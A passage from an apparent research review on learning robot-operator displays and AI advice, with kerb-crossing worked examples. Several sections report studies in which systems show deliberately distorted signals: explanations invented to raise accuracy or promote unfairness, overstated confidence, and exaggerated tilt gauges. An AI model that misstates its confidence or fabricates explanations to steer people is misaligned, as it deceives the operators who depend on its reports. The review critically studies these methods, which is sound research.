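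The researchers wrote the doctors' rules, so the perfect scores show only that the method can find a good formula when people follow such rules. Double counting could still happen at a kerb, though. If the forecasting program treats cold weather as a sign of ice, its 15 per cent forecast may already allow for the ice that an operator can see on the camera.

Better decisions do not prove that a display is informative. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted operator models to the decisions of 272 people on tasks such as judging whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw an AI system's recommendation and an explanation that scored each fact's contribution to it. Li and Yin then used the operator models to invent new scores. They started from random values and had no access to the AI system,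 so the invented scores could not show how it worked.

When Li and Yin tried to improve people's decisions, the invented explanations made people significantly more accurate than genuine ones did in three of the four tasks. When they used the same technique to promote prejudice, decisions became significantly more unfair to particular groups, again in three of the four. People rated the invented explanations as no less transparent or useful than the genuine ones. A company that trains a display this way would therefore have to check separately that each signal matches the facts, because it could not detect a false signal from operators' scores or opinions.

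### Learning when to offer advice

A system can also learn when to show advice without changing the advice itself. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people to estimate how likely defendants were to break the terms of their pretrial release. Each person first gave an unaided estimate. In one group, a program then decided whether to show an algorithm's estimate, and people who saw it could revise their own. The researchers had trained the program on earlier predictions, each labelled by whether the algorithm or the person had been closer to the truth.

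The program showed the algorithm's estimate in 37 per cent of cases, and its choice was right 74 per cent of the time. The table converts the paper's results to Brier scores, where lower is better.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 |
| At random | 0.245 |
| Always | 0.230 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.219 |
| Whenever it really was closer to the truth | 0.175 |

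Selective advice beat constant advice by a small margin, and the algorithm alone did better than either, at about 0.20. Because people with selective advice beat the algorithm on a second measure, the average size of the error, Noti and Chen conclude that they performed on a par with it. But an exaggerated answer can score better on that measure than an honest one. For a defendant with a 30 per cent chance of breaking the terms, answering "0 per cent" gives an average error of 0.30, while answering "30 per cent" gives 0.42.

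Noti and Chen also report error rates when every estimate above 30 per cent counts as "high risk". Compared with constant advice, selective advice cut the false-alarm rate from 38 to 23 per cent but raised the rate of missed violations from 42 to 51 per cent. If operators made errors at these rates at the kerbs, where the robot fails 13 per cent of the time, selective advice would reduce errors by 31 per cent. It would reduce the average loss by only 2 per cent, from 9.5 to 9.3 points, because a missed failure loses so many more points than an unnecessary takeover. A company that trained such a program would need to label the examples by loss instead of accuracy.

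People adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74 per cent of the time when advice was selective and 31 per cent when it was constant. Part of this difference may come from scarcity, since people in the random group who happened to see less advice followed it more. Constant advice also led people to imitate the algorithm, which never estimated zero. Unaided people estimated zero in 10.5 per cent of cases and were more accurate than usual when they did, but people given constant advice almost stopped doing so.

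Later work takes people's attention into account. *When not to help* (2025) models someone who may ignore advice, and plans when to give or withhold it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a system that learns what to disclose when it can disclose only a limited amount, and reports that the system helped more when people followed its advice.

### Learning which kind of help to offer

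Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, tested a system called Modiste, which learns what kind of support suits one person and starts with no information about them. For each new case, it looks up the most similar cases the person has already judged and uses them to estimate the person's error rate with each kind of support. It then chooses the kind with the lowest estimated error rate, but makes some allowance for trying kinds it has rarely used. Computer scientists call this a *contextual bandit* method.

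Eighty people took part, and thirty of them classified 100 images each, with no help, a program's prediction or the answers of other people. To make each source less useful on some images, the researchers corrupted different kinds of image for each, so nobody could do well with one source throughout. The better version of Modiste led to significantly fewer errors than every alternative, but each alternative had only five participants, and the comparison used each participant's last ten decisions.

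The other 50 people answered 60 questions each on subjects such as biology and mathematics, with or without a language model's answer. Modiste did no better on average than always showing the model's answer, because the answer helped most people in most subjects. Learning which support to give each person is worthwhile only when the help needed varies between people or cases.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) learned from past records instead of experimenting on each new user. The records came from 142 people who chose exercise programmes for fictional clients. For each choice, they had no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers sorted the situations into 64 types by topic, the person's knowledge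 and enjoyment of effortful thinking, and whether the AI system was right.

They then used *Q-learning*, which keeps a running value Q(c, k) for giving support k in situation c. After each recorded decision, it makes the update

Q(c, k) ← Q(c, k) + α[r + γ maxₖ′ Q(c′, k′) − Q(c, k)],

where r is the reward, α sets the size of the step, c′ is the next situation, and γ sets how much future rewards count. To maximise immediate accuracy, the researchers gave a reward for each correct choice and set γ to zero. To maximise what people learned, they rewarded correct answers on later questions without help and set γ to 0.99.

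In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the system trained for accuracy led to significantly better choices than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In each experiment, one group of participants was also more accurate than the AI system itself (75 per cent against 71 in the first, 77 against 73 in the second). Training for learning was much less successful, and beat training for accuracy only among people in the first experiment who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

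Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge a serious limitation in their accuracy results. Their system's input included whether the AI's recommendation was actually correct, whereas a real system would have only an estimate. It often withheld wrong recommendations, which no real system could do as reliably. At the kerb, a program with that information could identify which crossings would fail and would hardly need an operator.

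### Explanations trained on human decisions

The closest recent successor to Hilgard and colleagues' method trains a language model to write explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a person or an AI had written a short text. Each explanation listed features to look for but gave no verdict. The researchers fitted an operator model to the answers, then trained the language model to write explanations that the operator model predicted would lead to correct answers.

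In a test with 1,277 people, those who saw explanations trained on human decisions were right 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.2 per cent for those who saw only the text. Accuracy was 55.2 per cent when a language model's imitations replaced the human decisions in the training data. With explanations trained on people's preferences, accuracy was only about 54 per cent, although people preferred these explanations to untrained ones. The method also helped people guess the party of American politicians from their speeches, where accuracy was 61.7 per cent with trained explanations and 50.7 per cent without any.

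The operator model had predicted 71.2 per cent accuracy for the trained explanations, well above the observed 63.7 per cent. For explanations from the other training methods, its overall predictions were accurate or too low. Training against a fixed model tends to find signals whose benefit the model overestimates, and Shu and colleagues fitted their model only once. Under Hilgard and colleagues' procedure, they would have shown the new explanations to people, refitted the model and continued training.

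These explanations may also work largely by hinting at the answer. For texts by an AI, 81 per cent of the trained explanations pointed to features that people associate with AI writing, compared with under 40 per cent for every other method. A version of the language model trained to give a verdict was right 85.6 per cent of the time, so people would have done far better by copying it. The experiment had no group that saw a verdict, and did not test whether people could afterwards judge new texts better without explanations.

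### What a robot company would have to supply

None of these experiments involved robot operators. To use these methods, a company would need many decisions, a known loss, known outcomes and operators whose responses stay fairly stable. The table shows how many decisions each system needed for training.

| Source | What the system learned | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | Which support suits one person | 60 or 100 by that person |
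| Buçinca and colleagues | Which of four kinds of support to give | About 3,400 |
| Hilgard and colleagues | A face for each loan | About 6,000, including the tests |
| Noti and Chen | Whether to show advice | 6,250 |
| Shu and colleagues | How to word an explanation | 21,263 |

Ten operators who each judged 50 crossings a day would produce 6,000 decisions in 12 days and 21,263 in about 43. A simpler display would need fewer decisions. In their wildfire game, Straitouri and colleagues used a bandit method to learn only how far to narrow people's choices. Similar settings gave similar results, so each trial of one setting also provided evidence about nearby settings.

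The company can define a loss by setting penalties for failures and takeovers, as in the kerb example. If it sets them wrongly, training may remove distinctions that operators need, as the red and green lamp does for an operator who is penalised 20 points for each takeover. Showing the failure rate beside any learned signal would reduce the harm. An interface without information about the operator's goal has no such loss to minimise and needs a different method.

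Outcomes are harder to obtain, because when an operator takes over, nobody sees what the robot would have done. The loan and release experiments avoided this problem by using only past cases in which lenders had granted the loan or courts had released the defendant, so the researchers knew the outcome whatever the participants decided. A company could do the same by letting robots attempt test kerbs without interference, then asking operators to judge recordings that stop just before the crossing. It could reuse each recording with many displays, though operators might decide differently without time pressure or a real robot at risk.

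Even when an outcome is known, it is a noisy measure of how good the decision was. At the kerb with a 15 per cent failure rate, letting the robot proceed loses 5 points more on average than taking over, but any single crossing by the robot loses either 0 or 100. The company would need about 200 crossings at that kind of kerb to estimate the average loss to within 5 points. If it has well-calibrated failure rates, it can remove the effect of luck by scoring each decision by its average loss instead, as Fernandes and colleagues did with bus departures.

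Hilgard and colleagues assume that people respond in a fixed way, or that their responses have settled, and they could recruit new people for every round. This is the condition that robot operators are least likely to meet, because a robot company has the same operators every day and they learn. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) work out what this means for a doctor who predicts a patient's risk from up to three tests. The correct weights for the tests are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor uses 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Showing a test adds the square of the doctor's error in its weight to the average loss, and hiding a test adds the square of its correct weight.

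For a single patient, hiding the first test is best, with a loss of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for showing all three. But if the doctor learns the correct weight of a test after using it once, showing all three gives a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and none after that. Hiding the first test gives a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, so its total loss is higher by the third patient. A system that kept fitting the display to the doctor's present responses would always hide the first test, which is the most informative, and the doctor would never learn to use it.

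Operators may also change for reasons other than the display. For example, they may intervene later as they gain experience. An operator model fitted during a new team's first weeks would describe people who take over too readily, and a display trained on it might tone down its warnings. By the time the display was ready, the same operators might already be waiting too long.

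## Learning signals without knowing the operator's task

Training a display on the loss from people's decisions requires a definition of that loss, which a robot company may be unable to provide. One operator may want parcels delivered quickly while another is trying to protect a robot with a damaged wheel, and the interface has no record of what each operator wants. Christie and Losey designed LIMIT (Learning Interfaces to Maximize Information Transfer) for such cases. It learns an interface mapping from records of states, actions and hidden information, without a score for how well the operator did.

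In the running example, a person searches a room for a lost phone. The interface has the phone's position and controls two strips of lights, but the lights have no agreed meaning. If the person walks to different places when the phone is in different places, the lights must convey something about its position. LIMIT adjusts the signals so that the person's actions depend more strongly on the phone's position, without checking whether the person found the phone.

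### Mutual information as an objective

*Conditional mutual information* measures this dependence. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about the operator's action a that comes from learning the hidden information θ, when the state s is already known:

I(a; θ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, θ).

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two actions are equally likely and 0 when one action is certain. Mutual information is highest when every action is equally common overall and the hidden information determines which one the operator takes.

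Suppose the phone is on the left or the right equally often. A person who always walks towards it scores 1 bit, one who walks towards it 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53, and one who ignores the lights scores 0. A person who always walks away from the phone also scores 1 bit, because an observer could still work out where it was from the direction they walked.

Christie and Losey express the formula through two terms. *Convey* is P(a | s, θ), the chance of an action given the actual hidden information, with the same formula as in the first section. *Distinguish* is the chance of the same action averaged over everything the hidden information might have been:

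P(a | s) = Σ_θ′ P(a | s, θ′) · P(θ′).

The mutual information is then

Σ P(s, θ) · convey · log(convey / distinguish),

summed over all states, actions and values of θ. When the phone is on the left, the person who is right 90 per cent of the time walks left with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 overall. The signals should push these two numbers apart, so that walking left is likely when the phone is on the left and unlikely otherwise.

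Evidence that mutual information tracks performance comes from research on communication in the opposite direction, where machines interpret people's commands. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) measured the mutual information between commands and their effects in five datasets, which covered typing by eye gaze, steering a simulated robot arm and playing a video game. Its average rank correlation with people's true scores was 0.43, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the interfaces identically.

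In one set, the correlation was strongly negative at first. A computer assistant prevented crashes in a moon-landing game by overriding many of the player's commands, so the commands had less effect on the next instant even though the player did better. The correlation became positive when the researchers instead measured the commands' effect on the end of the game. They acknowledge that choosing the right delay requires some knowledge of what the user wants, so even this objective depends somewhat on the task.

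### Three networks and two losses

LIMIT trains three small neural networks because it cannot calculate mutual information directly. The operator's responses have no known formula, and positions and brightness vary continuously. The interface mapping g produces a signal from the state and the hidden information. The operator model h predicts an action from the state and the signal. A *decoder* d estimates the hidden information from a short sequence τ of predicted states and actions.

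The two losses correspond to the two terms above:

L_convey = Σ ‖a − h(s, g(s, θ))‖²,

L_distinguish = Σ ‖θ − d(τ(s, θ))‖².

The convey loss is low when the predicted response to the chosen signal matches what the operator did when the hidden information was θ. The distinguish loss is low when the decoder can recover θ from the actions the operator model predicts, which is possible only if different values of θ lead to different actions. Training minimises the sum of the two losses and continues while the operator uses the interface. The operator model and the decoder are used only for training.

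LIMIT draws recent records for training exponentially more often than old ones because people change how they read signals. Recent records also suit the convey loss better, because the loss recomputes each signal with the current mapping instead of using the one the operator saw. If the mapping has changed since a record was made, the operator model learns to pair the recorded action with a signal that did not cause it.

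LIMIT usually brought simulated people closer to the phone than the alternatives did. It was not always significantly better than a version trained on the distinguish loss alone, so much of the benefit may come from the decoder.

### Tests with lights, sound and touch

In an online study, 37 people looked at two coloured bars and guessed the position of a phone on a map. They made nine guesses with LIMIT's signals and nine with signals from a random formula, and saw the correct position after each guess. Christie and Losey had trained LIMIT beforehand with simulated people, and its signals did not adapt during the study. Guesses were significantly closer with LIMIT, and people rated its signals as more intuitive and easier to understand. But the improvement was small. The test statistic implies that the average difference in error was about an eighth of the standard deviation of those differences.

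In a second study, 11 people used LIMIT in person while it continued to learn from them. They did three tasks, each with a different kind of signal. The comparison method, *Bayesian optimisation*, searched for the settings of a simple formula that gave the best task scores, so it had information about the task that LIMIT lacked. The researchers trained both methods in advance with simulated partners, and people saw the correct answer after each attempt.

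| Signal | Hidden information | Error with LIMIT | Distance moved and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of two light strips | Position of a phone in a room | Lower | No significant difference |
| Pitch of a musical note | Correct position of a robot arm along a line | No significant difference | Both lower |
| Pressure in three air bags around the arm | Correct height, angle and distance of the arm | No significant difference | Both lower |

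With sound and touch, people ended about as close to the target as with the comparison method but got there sooner and with less wandering. These results are less certain than the reported significance suggests because the tests treat each attempt as independent. They use 110 comparisons for lights and sound and 55 for touch, all from only 11 people.

Neither study compared LIMIT with a good mapping designed by hand. For example, one light strip could get brighter as the phone's position moved to the right and the other as it moved forward, which a researcher could explain in a sentence. Beating a random formula or a slow search does not show that learned signals are better than such a mapping.

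### Adding what people expect of a signal

LIMIT's objective doesn't account for whether a mapping is intuitive. *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors* (Christie, Nemlekar and Losey, 2024) gives the example of a light on a self-driving car that is fully on for aggressive driving, half on for defensive driving and off for a style in between. Each style has its own signal, but most people would expect the light to be half on for the in-between style.

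They therefore added a third loss that penalises signals for departing from people's likely expectations. One version encourages *proportional* signals, so that similar hidden values get similar signals:

Σ exp(γ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²) · ‖g(s, θ₁) − g(s, θ₂)‖².

This works as intended only if γ is negative, so that the penalty falls mainly on pairs of similar values. With a positive γ, the formula would press hardest for similar signals when the hidden values were far apart. The other version, which the researchers call *convex*, encourages opposite signals for opposite values:

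Σ ‖g(s, θ) + g(s, −θ)‖².

This is zero when the signal for −θ is exactly the reverse of the signal for θ. It does not fix which extreme gets the bright light, so the interface can still adapt to the person. In simulation, the two expectations conflicted, because one groups signals together and the other spreads them out. The version with opposite signals did best and was the only one the researchers tested with people.

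Fifteen people tried that version as well as the original LIMIT and Bayesian optimisation. In one task they looked for hidden treasure, and in the other they had to pass a self-driving car without knowing whether it would keep its lane, move into theirs or move out of their way. With the opposite signals, they ended significantly closer to the treasure and had fewer collisions, though the difference in collisions was only borderline significant. They rated the signals as significantly more consistent in the treasure task, but the other ratings did not differ significantly.

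The expectation of opposites requires a natural midpoint, and a failure rate, unlike a position on a map, has none. A designer could set the midpoint at 10 per cent for the kerb, making 5 and 15 per cent opposites. But 10 per cent is the operator's threshold, which comes from the costs that LIMIT was supposed to work without.

In *A Modular Haptic Display with Reconfigurable Signals for Personalized Information Transfer*, Alvarez Valdivia, Christie and colleagues (2025) used mutual information to choose hardware for each person. Inflatable rings on the fingers could vary in pressure (four levels), contact area (three) or pulse frequency (two). For each of 13 people, a program ranked the three possible pairs of these signal types by expected information, based on the number of available signals and how much the person liked each type. People then guided a robot arm to one of 16 squares, or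 to one of seven ingredients and one of three plates.

In both tasks, people made significantly smaller errors with their top-ranked pair than with their lowest-ranked one, and took about the same time with both. The program recommended pressure and area to nine of the 13 people. That pair offers 12 combinations, compared with eight for pressure and frequency and six for area and frequency, so having more signals may explain part of its advantage. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues report that the other four people also did best with the pair recommended to them. This supports personalisation, but the evidence comes from only four people.

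### Equal information about the kerb, unequal value

The delivery robot example shows how far mutual information can diverge from usefulness. Suppose the interface has a two-colour lamp and must assign each of the four equally common kinds of kerb to one colour. The operator knows which kerbs each colour stands for and always makes the best choice. The table gives the value of information, in points per crossing, for an operator who loses 10 points for a takeover and for one who loses 20. The last column gives the average squared error, in squared percentage points, of a decoder that estimates the failure rate from the colour.

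| Kerbs that share a colour | Bits about the kerb | Value at 10 points | Value at 20 points | Decoder's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% with 5%; 15% with 30% | 1 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 29.3 |
| 2% with 15%; 5% with 30% | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 99.3 |
| 2% with 30%; 5% with 15% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 110.5 |
| 2%, 5% and 15%; 30% alone | 0.81 | 2 | 2.5 | 23.2 |

A lamp that uses one colour for two of the four kerbs and another for the rest carries one bit about the kerb. Depending on which kerbs share a colour, it is worth 3.25 points, 0.75 points or nothing to the 10-point operator. If the kerbs with failure rates of 2 and 15 per cent share a colour, the average failure rate for that colour is 8.5 per cent, so the operator should let the robot proceed. The other colour averages 17.5 per cent, so the operator should take over. The average loss is then 9.25 points, compared with 10 for taking over every time. More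 information doesn't necessarily help, since a lamp with a separate colour for each kerb carries two bits but is worth 3.25 points to this operator, the same as the best two-colour lamp.

LIMIT's decoder would do better here than mutual information alone, because squared error is lower when kerbs with similar failure rates share a colour. Among the lamps that divide the kerbs evenly, the most valuable one would give the lowest error. But the error is lower still for the lamp that singles out the 30 per cent kerb, and that lamp is worth only 2 points to the 10-point operator. The result also depends on how the designer expresses the risk. If the hidden information were the log odds of failure, ln(p / (1 − p)), the error would be lowest when the 2 and 5 per cent kerbs share one colour and the 15 and 30 per cent kerbs share the other.

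The 20-point operator benefits most from the lamp that singles out the 30 per cent kerb. However well an objective measures information, if it ignores the operators' penalties it must rank the lamps in the same order for both, so it will choose the wrong lamp for at least one of them.

### What operators can correct by adapting

Christie and Losey rely on the operator to know the task, since the interface does not. In their example, the interface shows blue when the phone is on the right and red when it is on the left, but the person reads the colours the other way round and walks away from the phone. The mutual information is already at its maximum, so the interface keeps the same signals. The person sees the poor result and swaps their reading of the colours. The interface therefore makes the signals distinct, and the operator learns how to respond to each one.

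Reddy and colleagues had 12 people steer a cursor with a mouse whose direction the computer had rotated by an unknown angle. The program adjusted the angle to increase mutual information, without knowing where anyone wanted the cursor to go. In under 30 minutes, people were moving the cursor much more directly to their targets than with random rotations. For most people, the angle settled near a value that gave either a normal mouse or a completely reversed one. Mutual information is the same for both, but people found the reversed mouse easy to understand and compensate for.

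At the kerb, an operator who reads the best two-colour lamp backwards can likewise recover by swapping the meanings of the two colours. But adaptation cannot help when a lamp gives 2 and 15 per cent the same colour, because the operator has no way to tell those kerbs apart. However long the operator practised, the average loss could not fall below 9.25 points.

Operators would also learn more slowly than the people in these studies, who saw the correct answer after every attempt. An operator who reads the colours the wrong way round lets the robot proceed at the two riskier kerbs. The robot succeeds there more than three times out of four, so the operator's reading usually seems right. At the safer kerbs, the operator takes over and never finds out that the robot would probably have succeeded.

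The interface's adaptation can also cause problems. Christie and Losey caution that LIMIT may be less efficient when people need to understand a signal almost immediately. In their simulations, the signals settled within ten interactions with a new person, but ten misunderstood warnings could be dangerous at a kerb. A company could avoid this by training the signals on recorded crossings and freezing them before anyone relies on them, though the interface would then stop adapting to the operator.

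### When the right action should not change

LIMIT assumes that people should act differently when the hidden information differs, which Christie and Losey name as its main limitation. In their example, an interface tells a driver where nearby cars and pedestrians are. A pedestrian walking along the opposite pavement shouldn't change how the driver drives, but LIMIT might learn signals that make the driver slow down or speed up. Christie and Losey suggest adding the task's reward to the training loss, which would require knowing the task.

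Their experiments mostly avoided this problem. In the phone and robot-arm tasks, the hidden information was the place to reach, so each place always called for a different movement. When someone supervises a robot, however, many different situations often call for the same few actions.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of kerb. The robot fails 2 per cent of the time at nine of them and 30 per cent at the tenth. The 10-point operator should take over only at the tenth, which gives an average loss of 2.8 points and 0.47 bits of mutual information between kerb and action. A lamp that made the operator take over at the tenth and four others would raise the mutual information to 1 bit, but it would also raise the average loss to 6 points. The operator could learn to ignore the lamp and always let the robot proceed, which would reduce the average loss to 4.8 points. If the lamp showed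 the same colour for the dangerous kerb and four safe ones, the operator could do no better than this, and the lamp would be worthless.

In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, an overview of the research group's work, Losey summarises an analysis of when robots should communicate. According to the analysis, communication is not worthwhile when the possible improvement is negligible or when the person struggles to understand the signal.

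### Conveying a forecast and its spread

In the experiments with people, the hidden information was positions, driving styles, ingredients and plates. The interface had the exact value of each, and none was a forecast that might turn out wrong. To convey a predicted outcome with its uncertainty, a designer could make θ a pair of numbers, such as the estimated failure rate and the width of the range around it, or the average and standard deviation of the robot's stopping distance. In principle, the three networks would not need to change.

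The operator's actions would need more thought. As the first section explained, an operator who must choose at once should make the same choice at the dry and snow-covered kerbs, despite the difference in certainty, but LIMIT would be rewarded for signals that made the operator act differently. A single choice between two actions also carries at most one bit, which is far too little for the decoder to recover two numbers.

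The objective makes more sense if the operator can also ask for another camera angle. Alternatively, the company could have operators set two sliders during training, one for the likely failure rate and one for how uncertain that rate is. The correct slider settings would then be the hidden information, as in the phone task. This would train the signals to be readable rather than to improve operators' decisions. On a screen, they would also have to work at least as well as printed text such as "5 per cent, possibly 1 to 25".

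The case for learned signals is stronger in sound and touch, where few conventions exist. Christie and Losey think learned signals are most important for replacing one sense with another, since neither the engineer nor the user knows in advance what a good mapping would be. For example, an operator watching the camera picture might feel the forecast through a wristband.

We found no study that used this objective to learn signals for a forecast and its spread. The closest work uses a fixed rule to convey a robot's uncertainty. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) describes air bags around a robot arm that a person guides by hand. Their pressure rises linearly from 1 to 3 pounds per square inch as the robot becomes less certain. *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022) compares these bags with a percentage on a screen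 and with a similar air bag lying on a table.

Losey describes one way to calculate the uncertainty, in which the robot trains several policies and the bags inflate when the policies recommend different actions in the same situation. The same overview proposes mutual information as the objective for communicating what a robot has learned, with the robot's learned settings as θ. One research group therefore already has both the objective and the uncertainty signal. An experiment combining them could use the straight-line pressure rule as the hand-designed comparison that the LIMIT studies lacked.

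## Changing a display to correct the operator's misreading

With LIMIT, operators have to work out what a signal means. Another approach uses a signal with an agreed meaning, such as a tilt gauge, that operators misread in a consistent way. The system predicts what the operator will believe after seeing each possible display, then shows the one that brings the operator's belief closest to the system's own, even if that display is inaccurate.

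In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) use the term *assistive state estimation* for changing a display to correct the operator's misreading. Suppose the delivery robot tilts as it climbs a kerb, and its operator reads every tilt on the gauge as 80 per cent of the angle shown. When the robot tilts by 10 degrees and the gauge shows 10, the operator believes the tilt is 8 degrees. If the gauge shows 12.5 degrees instead, the operator correctly believes the tilt is 10.

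### Matching the operator's belief to the system's

Write θ for the hidden information, as before, and b(θ) for the system's own belief about it. Write q(θ | x) for the belief that the system expects the operator to form after seeing signal x. The system chooses the signal that minimises

Σ_θ b(θ) · log[b(θ) / q(θ | x)].

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two beliefs. It is zero when they are identical and large when the system assigns a high probability to something the operator would think very unlikely.

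θ could be whether the robot would fail at the kerb. Suppose the system estimates a 15 per cent chance of failure, and the operator treats every stated chance as if it were 40 per cent as large.

| Chance of failure shown | What the operator believes | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6% | 0.052 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.012 |
| 37.5% | 15% | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.008 |

The system would show 37.5 per cent. An operator with a threshold of 10 per cent would then correctly take over, whereas the accurate figure would have led them to let the robot proceed. The calculation doesn't use the threshold, so an operator who loses 20 points for a takeover and misreads the number in the same way would also see 37.5 per cent. They would read it as 15 per cent and correctly let the robot proceed. Training a display on operators' decisions, by contrast, can favour one set of penalties.

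### Inferring the bias from past actions

The system has to learn how each operator misreads the display. After each attempt, it asks what the operator was trying to do and calculates a good policy π for that task. It then looks for the reading errors that would make the operator's actions sensible. If φ describes those errors, the predicted chance of action a after signal x is

P(a | x) = Σ_θ π(a | θ) · q_φ(θ | x),

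and the system picks the φ that makes the recorded actions most probable. The full version also takes account of earlier signals and actions.

Suppose the operator was trying to keep the robot upright, and the best policy is to start correcting at a tilt of 8 degrees. The records show that this operator always waits until an accurate gauge reads 10. The system infers that the operator sees 10 as 8, and so perceives 80 per cent of the actual tilt. The task has to be specified only while the system is learning, and afterwards the system can correct the gauge for other tasks without being told what they are.

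### Twelve people and four tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people, who each did four tasks. The researchers specified the bias in advance for two of the tasks, and the system had to learn it for the other two.

In the first of the specified tasks, people identified a handwritten digit while the computer revealed it one row of pixels at a time, in an order the system chose. In the second, people steered a racing car using a picture that froze for a quarter of a second at a time. The system replaced the frozen picture with a generated forecast of the current picture, much as a predictor display does.

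The system learned the bias in a navigation task and a moon-landing game. In the navigation task, people crossed a grid using short messages about objects in front of them, but a third of the 78 objects were missing from their map. The system learned to stop mentioning the objects that weren't on the map. In the game, people had to keep a spacecraft level. The researchers made the craft hard to see so that people relied on a separate tilt indicator, which the system could turn away from the true angle. It learned to exaggerate the tilt by different amounts for different people.

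The table gives the results, with ratings out of 7. For the last three tasks, the size of the gain comes from the paper's test statistics and is in standard deviations of the individual gains.

| Task | Effect of assistance on performance | Rating without and with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 74.2% right, against 71.7% with rows in random order | None reported |
| Driving | Higher score, by about 1.8 | "I was able to keep the car on the road": 1.67 and 3.75 |
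| Navigation | Reached the goal sooner, by about 1.2 | "I often found the guidance helpful": 6.00 and 6.92 |
| Moon landing | Less tilt, by about 0.7 | "I could tell when the lander was tilted": 5.67 and 6.33 |

All four improvements were statistically significant, but only the moon landing experiment used a deliberately inaccurate signal. The rows of pixels and the messages about objects were accurate, and the system only selected the most useful ones. The generated pictures of the road were more accurate than the frozen ones they replaced. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence for selecting and updating information than for distorting it.

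The moon-landing result is also the hardest to interpret. Everyone flew without assistance first, so practice could have contributed, although the researchers note that performance was steady during the unassisted flights and improved sharply once assistance began. They measured tilt during the descent but did not report how many craft landed safely. People did not feel significantly more able to straighten the craft before it tilted out of control.

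It is also unclear whether people had underestimated the tilt. An indicator that moves further is easier to see, so exaggeration might help even someone who reads angles perfectly. The policy that the system assumed depended only on the direction of the tilt. Under that policy, someone who saw 80 per cent of every tilt would fire the same thrusters as someone who saw all of it, so it is hard to see how their actions could reveal the size of the error. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure people's beliefs, and so could not tell whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvements.

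The researchers could measure beliefs in simulation, where a simulated blind person walked through a house while the system named one nearby object at a time. When the system chose at random from the objects in view, the person typically gave their true position a probability of about 18 per cent, and reached the goal 73 per cent of the time. When it chose objects by the divergence formula, that probability rose to about 49 per cent, and the person always reached the goal. However, the system had an exact model of how the simulated person formed beliefs, and everything it told them was true.

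### Altering a stated probability

Later experiments have altered the confidence that an AI system reports. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) fitted an operator model to thousands of answers that people gave before and after seeing advice, to predict whether a person would change their answer and by how much. They then used the model to find how to distort the stated confidence so that final answers would be most accurate.

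The best distortion overstated the confidence and gave it a minimum, so that advice close to a coin toss still looked fairly certain. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for dating paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities. The advice was right for about 90 per cent of the paintings, while people alone were right for 64 per cent, so almost anything that made people follow the advice more would have helped. At the kerb, such a minimum would hide the cases where the robot's confidence is low, which are the ones where an operator might improve the decision.

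Vodrahalli and colleagues aimed to change people's answers, whereas Reddy and colleagues aimed to correct people's beliefs. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their system can mislead users, and they say the method is currently unsuitable for practical use. They also gave participants no feedback on individual questions, so participants could not discover that the confidence was too high.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, came closer to correcting a misreading. They started from a formula in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory for the weight w that people give to a stated probability p:

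w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

With γ set to 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans, the formula predicts that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The researchers inverted the formula to find the number that people would perceive as the true probability. They tested these corrected numbers with 150 people who used rain forecasts and 175 who judged loans. In both tasks, people's choices correlated more closely with the corrected numbers than with ordinary calibrated ones, but trust did not change. The closer correlation doesn't establish that the choices were better. The researchers also used the same value of γ for everyone.

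An experiment on teaching favoured the opposite distortion to Vodrahalli and colleagues'. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was of a type linked to cancer. They practised with predictions from a program that was right about 94 per cent of the time, then worked alone. Some saw the program's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Others saw well-calibrated probabilities, and the rest saw only its answers.

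Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration in later judgements made without advice, reducing the average squared gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices had been far too confident, and seeing cautious probabilities made their own less extreme in general but did not teach them which cells deserved more doubt. Overstated confidence improved decisions made with advice at hand, so a designer who wanted to correct operators would have to decide whether those decisions mattered more than later, unaided judgements.

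### The argument for an inaccurate display

The argument for showing 12.5 degrees when the true value is 10 assumes that the gauge is meant to give the operator an accurate belief, that the operator's reading is biased, that the bias is stable, and that the system knows the bias. If all of this is true, the operator will believe the correct value when shown 12.5 degrees but not when shown 10.

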